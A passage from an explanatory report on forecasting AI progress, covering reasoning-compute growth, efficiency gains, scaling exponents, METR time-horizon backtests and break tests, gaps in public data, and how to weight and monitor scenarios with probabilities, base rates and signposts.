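One forecast about these inputs has already reached its target date. Hobbs and colleagues' OECD paper of February 2026 included a chart from Epoch AI indicating that growth in the compute used to train models to reason "would likely slow by 2026". OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had used ten times as much of this compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. At that pace, reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs used in total, and it could then grow no faster than they did, about fourfold a year.

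The OECD text gives the earlier growth as tenfold a year, whereas Epoch AI assumed tenfold every three to five months. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, had used about 6×10²³ FLOP for this stage, while the largest runs at the time used a little over 10²⁶. If reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months, it reaches the level of those runs in about 11 months. At tenfold a year, it would take until 2030, so the forecast for 2026 makes sense only with the faster rate.

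Direct evidence is scarce, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than went into originally training its base model. If so, at least one model has passed the crossover between the two, though not necessarily one of the largest.

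Calculating how many chips a trend would require gives a firmer answer about whether it can continue. Had reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every four months from DeepSeek-R1's level, a single model would have needed 6×10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026. That would occupy about 23 million H100 equivalents for 100 days, running at 30 percent of their top speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Starting from a tenth of R1's compute would delay the shortage by only four months.

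The pace between o1 and o3 almost certainly did not last through 2026, and in that sense the forecast was right. It is unclear from the public record when the slowdown began or whether developers ran short of compute or of good tasks. Growth might still be continuing at tenfold a year, the rate in the OECD text.

### Efficiency in place of physical growth

All these limits concern physical inputs, but developers can also get more out of the same inputs. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argued in March 2026 that they will have to. Lu interprets the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the arithmetic that a plain version of the model would require. The energy it takes depends on efficiency:

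energy = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here includes better chips, less precise arithmetic, models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and software that keeps the chips busy. If a developer has the same energy budget every year and efficiency doubles *β* times a year, its total compute after *t* years, relative to the start, is

*C*(*t*) / *C*(0) = 1 + (2^(*βt*) − 1) / (*β* ln 2)

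With Lu's exponent, the error above the scaling law's floor is proportional to *C*^(−0.063). The table applies this formula to ten years.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Compute after 10 years (start = 1) | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 86% of its starting level |
| 0.5 | 90 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 347 | 69% |
| 2 | 756,000 | 43% |

The rate of 0.75 matches an older estimate for image recognition software, which needed half as much compute every 16 months. Lu also calculates a rate of 4.1 from the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, but cautions that the two measures are not comparable.

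The word "requires" is justified only if the energy budget is fixed. With Lu's exponent, cutting the error above the floor by a tenth takes about 5.3 times the compute. A developer that wants to do this every year on a fixed budget needs 2.4 efficiency doublings a year, but only 1.1 if its budget grows 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency gains become indispensable when budgets stop growing, because until then a larger budget can also provide compute for the next improvement.

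Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about a world where budgets have stopped growing. They estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. These gains alone would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. With growing investment as well, they estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If investment levelled off and the other trends held, a tenfold gain would take 20 months instead of 12.

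Recent data show that efficiency accounts for part of the growth in capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold by mid-2025. Their total capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, but their total raw computing speed had grown only 2.6-fold. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. In a check with a real model, one of the newest chips achieved only about half the calculated performance. Epoch AI also estimates that this chip has eight times the capacity of its predecessor, but expects only a 2.2-fold gain from the next generation.

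Efficiency may also depend on physical growth. Hobbs and colleagues cite one analysis in which the most important recent algorithms greatly improved large models but did little or nothing for small ones. They also cite another which found that limits on compute would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress. If the first analysis is right, a halt in physical growth would eventually slow efficiency gains too. Forecasters should therefore test efficiency separately instead of assuming it will make up for a shortage of chips or power.

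### A table of refutable claims

The values below that would refute the claims are judgement calls. For data centres, they are lower than the published forecast by roughly the usual error in Epoch AI's estimates, so measurement error alone is unlikely to refute a claim. The count of very large models comes from Epoch AI, which expected about 30 by the start of 2027. This count is a weaker test than the physical measures because it can also fall short if developers publish less.

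| Claim | Measure | Refuting value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply keeps its pace | H100 equivalents sold worldwide during the year | Less than twice the 2026 total | End of 2027 |
| The world has 200 million AI chips | Total H100 equivalents sold | Fewer than 200 million | End of 2028 |
| Power for the largest site doubles | MW for computing hardware already in operation | No site above 1,600 MW | Mid-2028 |
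| OpenAI reaches "low double-digit" gigawatts | Capacity in use, as disclosed by OpenAI | Less than 10 GW | End of 2027 |
| The largest sites open on schedule | H100 equivalents in operation at one site | No site above 2.7 million | Mid-2028 |
| Capital keeps growing | Combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2027 total below the 2026 total | Early 2028 |
| Training runs stay on the path to 2×10²⁹ FLOP | Largest disclosed or estimated run | Below 10²⁷ FLOP, if developers disclose enough to judge | End of 2027 |
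| Very large models become common | Notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Fewer than 20 | Start of 2027 |
| Human text does not yet limit training | Distinct human text in the largest disclosed datasets | No increase over two model generations | End of 2028 |
| New tasks keep up with reinforcement learning | Growth in distinct tasks and in compute, as disclosed by a developer | Tasks grow less than half as fast as compute over two model generations | End of 2028 |
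| Growth in reasoning compute slowed by 2026 | Reasoning compute of successive models from one developer | A tenfold rise within five months, between two models released in the second half of 2026 | When a developer publishes the figures |
| Efficiency can replace physical growth | Compute cost of a fixed AI workload | Falls less than twofold during 2027 | Early 2028 |

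## How to test whether more compute and data still bring more capability

Even if developers get all the chips, power and tasks they want, AI will become more capable only if these inputs keep lowering a model's error and lower error keeps producing useful abilities. Evidence that error is still falling doesn't show that useful abilities are still growing.

### What ten times the compute buys

In a scaling law, the error above the floor is proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies this error by 10^(−*a*), and halving the error takes 2^(1/*a*) times the compute. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate that halving it takes about 90 times the compute for language models that balance size and data well, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.154, much larger than Lu's.

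| Exponent *a* | Error above the floor after ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 (Lu) | 86% | 60,000 times |
| 0.1 (illustrative) | 79% | 1,000 times |
| 0.154 (Fogelson and colleagues) | 70% | 90 times |

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, halving the error takes 2.8 years with the largest of these exponents and 6.8 years with the smallest.

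Fogelson and colleagues link error to ability with a simple model. The error above the floor, *L*, is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the right next token. If a correct answer takes *T* tokens and the model has to get each one right independently, then

success = *e*^(−*L* × *T*)

Suppose *L* starts at 0.01 and the exponent is 0.154.

| Compute (start = 1) | Error above the floor | Success on a 100-token answer | Success on a 1,000-token answer |
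|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.0070 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 71% | 3.2% |

The error falls by 30 percent at each step. Over all the steps, the chance of getting the short answer right roughly doubles, while the chance of getting the long answer right rises about 700-fold but only reaches 3 percent. Real models can word an answer in many ways and correct their own mistakes, so these figures only illustrate how unevenly ability can respond to a smooth fall in error.

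A developer can test the scaling law by fitting it to small training runs and checking whether it predicts the error of a larger one. Even if the prediction is right, someone still has to test the larger model on useful tasks.

### Backtesting the time-horizon trend

In a backtest, a forecaster applies a method to old data and checks the result against what happened next:

1. Pick a cut-off date and ignore everything published later, including corrections to older data.
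2. Fit the method and write down a forecast with a range.
3. Measure how far the forecast missed. For a quantity that grows exponentially, count the miss in doublings.
4. Do the same with a rival method, such as a trend fitted only to the latest two years.
5. Repeat with other cut-off dates.

Without a rival forecast for comparison, the forecaster can't tell whether a miss was avoidable. Testing from extra cut-off dates adds less evidence than it seems to, because forecasts from neighbouring dates share most of their data.

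AI forecasters have had few chances to compare their forecasts with outcomes. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, and recommended comparing influential models with events as they unfold. The time horizon is one of the few measures that already allow such a comparison.

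Most time-horizon data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about one hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) twenty months later. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), instead reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

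Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. METR's estimate is 3.6 months. The two figures can differ because a curve fitted to many models need not pass through the points for any two of them.

The old trend was therefore too slow by almost two doublings. People who test whether scaling still works usually look for a slowdown, but a structural break can also be an acceleration. The OECD scenario in which progress merely continues uses the same seven-month rule, so it has the same problem.

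A trend fitted to a shorter period would have given a better forecast. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and recalculated the trend on both the original and revised sets. METR (2026) also gives separate doubling times for the years since 2023. The table shows each trend extended from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
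| Since 2019, as first published | 7 months | 7 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 25 hours |

Only the first row is a proper backtest. Nobody could have calculated the other two in March 2025, because they include models released later that year.

### Why the new tasks limit the comparison

METR changed its tasks because they had become too easy for the models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the latest models could already do nearly all of the revised set. Evaluators can't measure a long horizon precisely with short tasks. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is almost four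 doublings above the bottom, so the measurement could miss more than a year of progress.

New tasks can also make the same progress count as more doublings. The switch in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although the estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured on both task sets and found that one doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised ones. At that rate, the change of tasks alone would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months. If the November tasks had the same effect again, the doubling time would fall to 4.8 months, still longer than the observed 4.2.

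Estimates of how long the new tasks take humans are also less certain. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

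An error that affects only the new, long tasks distorts the estimated growth rate, whereas one that affects every task equally cancels out. If such a distortion made the 27-hour figure 2.3 times too high, the true horizon would be about 12 hours and the doubling time 5.6 months. If the figure were too low by the same factor, the horizon would be 62 hours and the doubling time 3.4 months. The seven-month trend would still hold only if the estimates of human time were almost four times too high for the new tasks relative to the old ones. An upward break from that trend is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

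The best remedy would be to run many of the same models on both sets of tasks. Costa calculates that METR would need about 31 shared models to reliably detect a 10 percent change in scale, while seven would reliably reveal only a change of about 25 percent. Useful models may be hard to find, because early ones fail nearly all the long tasks and recent ones complete nearly all the short ones.

### Testing for a structural break

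A structural-break test checks more formally whether a trend has changed. The analyst plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. They fit one line to all the models, then separate lines to those released before and after a possible break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement is evidence of a break only if it is larger than chance would usually produce.

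Suppose there are 20 models, a single line leaves a total squared error of 6, and two lines leave 4. The test statistic is

*F* = [(6 − 4) / 2] / [4 / (20 − 4)] = 4

The first 2 in a denominator is the number of extra parameters, which are a second starting level and a second slope. If the analyst named the date of the break in advance, a value above about 3.6 would occur by chance less than one time in 20, so the break would pass the test. If the analyst tried every date and kept the best one, the threshold would rise to roughly 6 and the same break would fail. The higher threshold also applies if the analyst chose the date because the chart appears to bend there.

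Successive models from one developer also share methods and staff, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 independent measurements would.

An analyst also has to distinguish a jump from a change of slope. After a jump, progress returns to its old pace from a higher level, so the old forecast is wrong by a fixed amount of time, whereas after a change of slope the error keeps growing.

The dispute over Anthropic's recent progress is about whether its models' capabilities jumped once or began improving faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that an index of its models' benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, results from the public models alone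 could still be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, from early 2026, with no change in pace. Results from unreleased models rule out a jump alone. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the data well with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

The faster trend is about 29 index points a year, which makes the old one about 15. A 10-point jump followed by the old pace would add 25 points after one year, while a switch to the faster pace with no jump would add 29. After three years, the totals would be 55 and 87. A three-year forecast therefore depends heavily on which change occurred, but a forecaster can barely distinguish the two from the early data.

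Outsiders can't do much to resolve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors for part of the time.

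A failed trend does not necessarily mean that a radically new era has begun. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a "forecastability test", under which abrupt failures of simple scaling models across several fields would support the view that AI has left the normal pattern of technological change. The seven-month trend failed, but a faster exponential curve replaced it, which is an equally simple model.

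### Comparing models that differ only in compute

Backtests and break tests cannot identify what caused the progress, because developers changed their compute, data and methods at the same time. A better test of compute compares models of different sizes that one developer trained in nearly the same way.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models' time horizons by running METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. They then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute for each combination of model family and benchmark. A single slope for all 30 points, which span roughly a ten-thousandfold range of compute, explained 91 percent of the variation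 within these groups.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with what a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same error. The share of variation explained by the line rose to 95 percent, with a slope of 0.454.

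With a slope of 0.454, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. Fogelson and colleagues describe a model in which a task is a chain of independent steps and the horizon is inversely proportional to the error per step. If that error fell with an exponent of 0.154, ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by only 1.4. The error alone would therefore suggest a much smaller gain, so forecasters need to measure the effect of compute on ability directly.

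Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the test is narrow. It covers two families of models from 2024, and there are still hints of diminishing returns at the top of the range. Developers have since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, where the returns could be higher or lower.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues used their result to estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon *H* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*:

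*H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute *X*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*b*) × *X*^*m*

The exponent *b* represents how much harder new ideas become to find, and *m* is the return to extra experiments. If *X* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *m*/*b* times that of *X*. The growth rate of the horizon is then

growth of *H* = *s* × [growth of *C* + (*m*/*b*) × growth of *X*]

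where *s* is the slope from the same-method test. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The effect is this strong because a slowdown in compute also slows the algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues used data on OpenAI, which had the longest record of both compute and horizons. They estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and converted dollars into FLOP. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by the technology news site The Information. After 2030, they held spending growth at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at roughly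 its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Projected effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50 percent success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent success | 7 years later than the trend |
| One-week tasks at 50 percent success | 2 years later than the trend |
| One-week tasks at 50 percent success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years later than the trend |

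A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 to 14 months, a milestone three doublings away when growth slows arrives 21 months late, while one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

Whitfill and colleagues checked two of their assumptions. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Allowing for diminishing returns had a much larger effect (last row), so they treat their main delay estimates as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

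They also used the model to estimate that algorithms had improved about 3.5-fold a year. The 95 percent interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the horizon data provide little evidence about how much of past progress came from algorithms.

The steady growth of both compute and horizons before 2025 only weakly supports the model, because anything else that grew exponentially over those years, such as OpenAI's staff, would also fit the horizons. The assumption about experiments also excludes the case in which automated researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, so the forecast doesn't apply above the threshold for automated research.

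Events since March 2025 are a harder test of the model. In the model, compute growth would have to rise from, say, fivefold a year to almost fifteenfold to shorten the doubling time from 7 to 4.2 months. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You reports that spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Compute grows faster than spending because computing gets cheaper, but nowhere near fast enough to reach fifteenfold. Part of the speed-up may come from the new tasks, and the rest would have to come from something the model leaves out or holds constant.

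One candidate is the help AI gives researchers. The news agency AP reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting this extra compute, he puts AI's share below half.

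One formula he uses makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress 1.46 times, while doubling both inputs doubles its speed. If Tadepalli is right, compute for experiments still matters a great deal, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, and a shortage would slow progress. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast probably exaggerates the delay if METR's larger share for AI is right.

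Faster progress also changes which milestones a slowdown could delay. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so a 27-hour horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach it. If each doubling takes 4.2 months, models would reach a one-month horizon around October 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. A scenario writer who keeps that slowdown should therefore apply it to later milestones or to higher success rates.

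### Which tests the public data rule out

Costa set out to forecast AI capability from public data but found too few usable measurements, so he audited the data instead. His sample, which is not exhaustive, has 62 AI systems released up to August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 open-weight.

Training compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Only seven systems in the sample have both. Because companies choose what to disclose, the values are unlikely to be missing at random, and an analyst can't safely estimate them from the other systems.

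| Test | Data it needs | Possible with Costa's sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest of horizons over time | Dated horizons | Yes, but the tasks changed |
| Structural break in horizons over time | Many dated horizons on one scale | Roughly, since 26 systems have a horizon |
| Structural break in the returns to compute | Horizon and compute for many systems before and after the break | No |
| Same-method comparison of leading models | Horizon and compute for several sizes trained alike | No |
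| Separating compute from better algorithms | Both figures for systems with varied methods | No |

Seven points are too few for a useful test of whether the trend has broken. Fitting two lines takes four parameters, which leaves only three degrees of freedom to estimate the noise. The test also couldn't cover the recent acceleration, because there are no compute figures for closed systems from 2026. With public data, it is therefore as hard to establish that more compute has stopped adding capability since 2025 as it is to establish that it adds more than ever.

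Whitfill and colleagues worked around the missing data by estimating a whole company's compute and inferring some horizons from benchmarks. Both steps add assumptions that direct measurements would avoid. METR could supply some of the missing data by running its tasks on open-weight models, whose compute is easier to estimate. For the leading closed models, developers would have to disclose their compute figures or let an outside evaluator use them in confidence.

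The record also depends heavily on one source. METR's revised time-horizon tasks supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in the audit. An error in those tasks would affect all 52, and no other programme has a comparable series to check them against.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Even with perfect data, a forecaster would have to choose between measuring capability by success rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, and by time horizon, which has no upper limit. In the model with independent steps, a system with horizon *H* completes a task of length *ℓ* with probability 0.5^(*ℓ*/*H*). The table shows two successive 27-fold increases in the horizon.

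| Horizon | Success on 4-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.5% | 6% | almost 0 |
| 27 hours | 99.8% | 90% | 36% |
| 729 hours | 99.99% | 99.6% | 96% |

The horizon grows by the same factor in both steps of the table, but someone who tests only 4-minute tasks would conclude that progress had nearly stopped before the table begins. On 4-hour tasks, a large gain is followed by a small one, which looks like a slowdown. On 40-hour tasks, the second gain is the larger one, which looks like an acceleration.

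Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this for two developers, one with an exponentially growing compute budget and one with a fixed budget that benefits only from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any measure that has an upper limit and doesn't fall as compute grows, but it can keep growing on a measure without a limit, such as the time horizon. In chess, for example, a cheap phone now beats the world champion, so more compute adds almost nothing to its win rate against people, though a stronger engine may still gain from more compute when it plays other programs.

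They recommend choosing a measure based on what the user values. A company that checks its AI's work every few hours cares about the success rate within that interval, and will eventually gain little from larger models, while a company that wants to delegate ever longer projects will keep gaining. A scenario about whether investors keep paying for compute therefore has to specify what customers are buying.

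In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps. If so, a benchmark can rank two models but can't establish that progress is speeding up. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found such a distortion in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 1 to 27 hours is above the distorted range, so the distortion can't explain the recent speed-up.

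Two measures can also give different results for the same model. Claude Mythos was far above the trend in time horizons, but Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was close to the trend on Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities. A break from the trend that appears only in time horizons might reflect progress in software work alone.

The required success rate also matters, because some tasks are worth automating only at 98 percent success or more (METR, 2026). If the steps in a task succeed or fail independently, a system that succeeds on 50 percent of 27-hour tasks would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take about 9 hours and 98 percent of tasks that take about 47 minutes. These task lengths assume a person new to the project, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

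AI agents seem to be improving more slowly on work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If each step of a task succeeds or fails independently, both increases imply that the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months, roughly half the pace of METR's latest trend. This conversion is rough, since researchers may have assigned harder work as the agents improved.

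Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The capability index would suggest tasks 33 times as long. Sixteen minutes is also much shorter than the success rates on longer tasks would imply if only length mattered. The kind of work makes a large difference too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

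Judgement is even harder to measure with a time horizon. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. A forecaster can therefore use the 27-hour horizon for well-specified software work, but a scenario in which AI takes over research needs separate evidence about how well AI chooses what to work on.

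## How to weight, monitor and score the scenarios

Someone with a finished set of scenarios still has to decide how much money and attention to give each one, and to notice when events start to favour one of them. Probabilities would help with both, but scenario writers disagree about whether to use them.

### The dispute over probabilities

Shell gave no probabilities for its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2022), in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, explain that this was because probabilities require a complete list of outcomes, only one of which can happen, and nobody can list every possible future decades ahead. Opponents of using probabilities also argue that they tie people's thinking to the known past. The experiment on prompts partly supports this, since people asked for "probable" values gave narrower ranges than people asked for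 "surprising" ones.

A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde illustrate this with a woman who may bet on three tennis matches. She has studied both players in one match and expects it to be very close. In another, she has never heard of either player. In the last, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which. She would give each player a 50 percent chance in all three matches, yet she might bet only on the match she has studied. They therefore propose ranking driving forces by "evidential weight", roughly the amount of relevant evidence about them, and building scenarios around the important forces with the least evidential weight. This is a reasonable way to choose uncertainties, but it doesn't tell a planner how much to spend on each scenario.

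Forecasters reply that stories without probabilities mislead people, because adding detail makes a story seem more likely but actually makes it less likely. A story with six steps that are each 80 percent likely has only a 26 percent chance of happening. Adding a vivid, equally likely seventh step might make the story more convincing, but would lower its chance to 21 percent. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, give the example of people who think a war with China after a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than one from any cause, which is impossible.

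Forecasters who consider many futures can make a related error and give them probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. For example, they might give five mutually exclusive futures a 30 percent chance each. In his 2005 book on experts' political forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that open-minded experts did best overall. But they could also get confused and make this mistake, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site.

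According to a 2007 study of climate scenarios by Parson and colleagues, cited by the European Environment Agency, probabilities help most when a few measurable variables separate the scenarios and many different people will use them. They help least when the scenarios are rich stories for a small group that the writers know. The OECD gave no probabilities for its AI scenarios, but by this rule they were good candidates, because they differ mainly in speed and many governments may use them.

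### Short-range questions for long-range scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock suggest a compromise, in which forecasters give probabilities for short-range questions instead of whole scenarios. The analyst picks a cluster of questions whose answers would help show which scenario is emerging, collects forecasts and updates them as events settle the questions. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test.

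One example starts from four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "triumphant" to "imploding". Questions for the triumphant scenario include whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. The answer to both was no. That is only weak evidence against the scenario, because such rapid growth was unlikely in 2023 even for a China on its way to dominance. A good question is one whose answer would depend on which scenario was unfolding.

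Question clusters can alert an analyst earlier than ordinary lists of warning signs, because a forecast can change before the event happens. But Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. The analyst therefore has to keep writing new questions, and must still weight a scenario for 2050 largely by judgement.

AI forecasters already use something similar. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that helps track a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capability. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81 percent. They also expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half the actual figure. Asking only one of these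 questions would have given a misleading picture of how fast AI was progressing.

### A base rate for sudden jumps

Before looking at current evidence, a forecaster can ask how often technologies have broken with their trends. The research group AI Impacts studied this for past technologies. Its definition of a discontinuity differs from the one used so far: it means a sudden jump far ahead of a trend, whether or not the change lasts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, used the following method:

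1. Collect technologies that might have jumped and find historical data on their performance.
2. Estimate the rate of past progress at each point.
3. Calculate how many years early each new data point arrived.
4. Record jumps of more than 10 and more than 100 years, and judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. At that rate, it would take 100 years to reach 800. If a new machine reaches 800 in five years, it is 95 years early.

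Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least a century. In 12 trends (32 percent), a jump of at least a century clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, caused all of these jumps.

The 32 percent is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that only about four, or 8 percent of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Neither figure applies to a particular decade, since some of the trends cover centuries, so a yearly rate suits scenarios better. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 clear, large jumps per trend per year. If a set of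 scenarios follows five independent trends for ten years, the chance of at least one such jump is therefore about 5 percent.

But this rate is hard to apply to AI. Training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, so a jump of ten years would be a millionfold increase and a jump of 100 years would be about a 10⁶⁰-fold increase. A fast trend can therefore break in important ways without coming near AI Impacts' threshold. The study also measured only sudden advances, so its figures don't apply to stalls, financial crises or wars. And the size of a jump depends on the curve the analyst fits to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating.

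The cases can also help analysts find possible jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that early aeroplanes kept getting faster but did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because they could not fly far enough. When they could fly far enough in 1919, the record jumped because it reflected years of improvement in speed all at once. An analyst could have anticipated a similar jump for intercontinental missiles by watching the range and speed of rockets. In AI, the equivalent might be an agent that improves steadily but is too unreliable to work unsupervised. Once its error rate fell below the level that companies accept, the amount of unsupervised work could jump.

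### How to write a signpost

A signpost needs a measure, a threshold, a date and the scenario it favours. The writer should also say who will publish the measurement and what happens if the method changes. These examples use measures and scenarios from earlier sections:

| Measure | Threshold | Date | Scenario it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for a public model, at 50 percent success | At least 80 hours | End of July 2027 | The recent fast pace continues |
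| Capital spending by the four largest cloud companies | Lower in 2027 than in 2026 | Early 2028 | Investors and lenders retreat |
| Rental price of an H100 chip, when yearly chip sales have fallen | At least 25 percent higher than a year earlier | End of 2027 | A crisis disrupts the chip supply |
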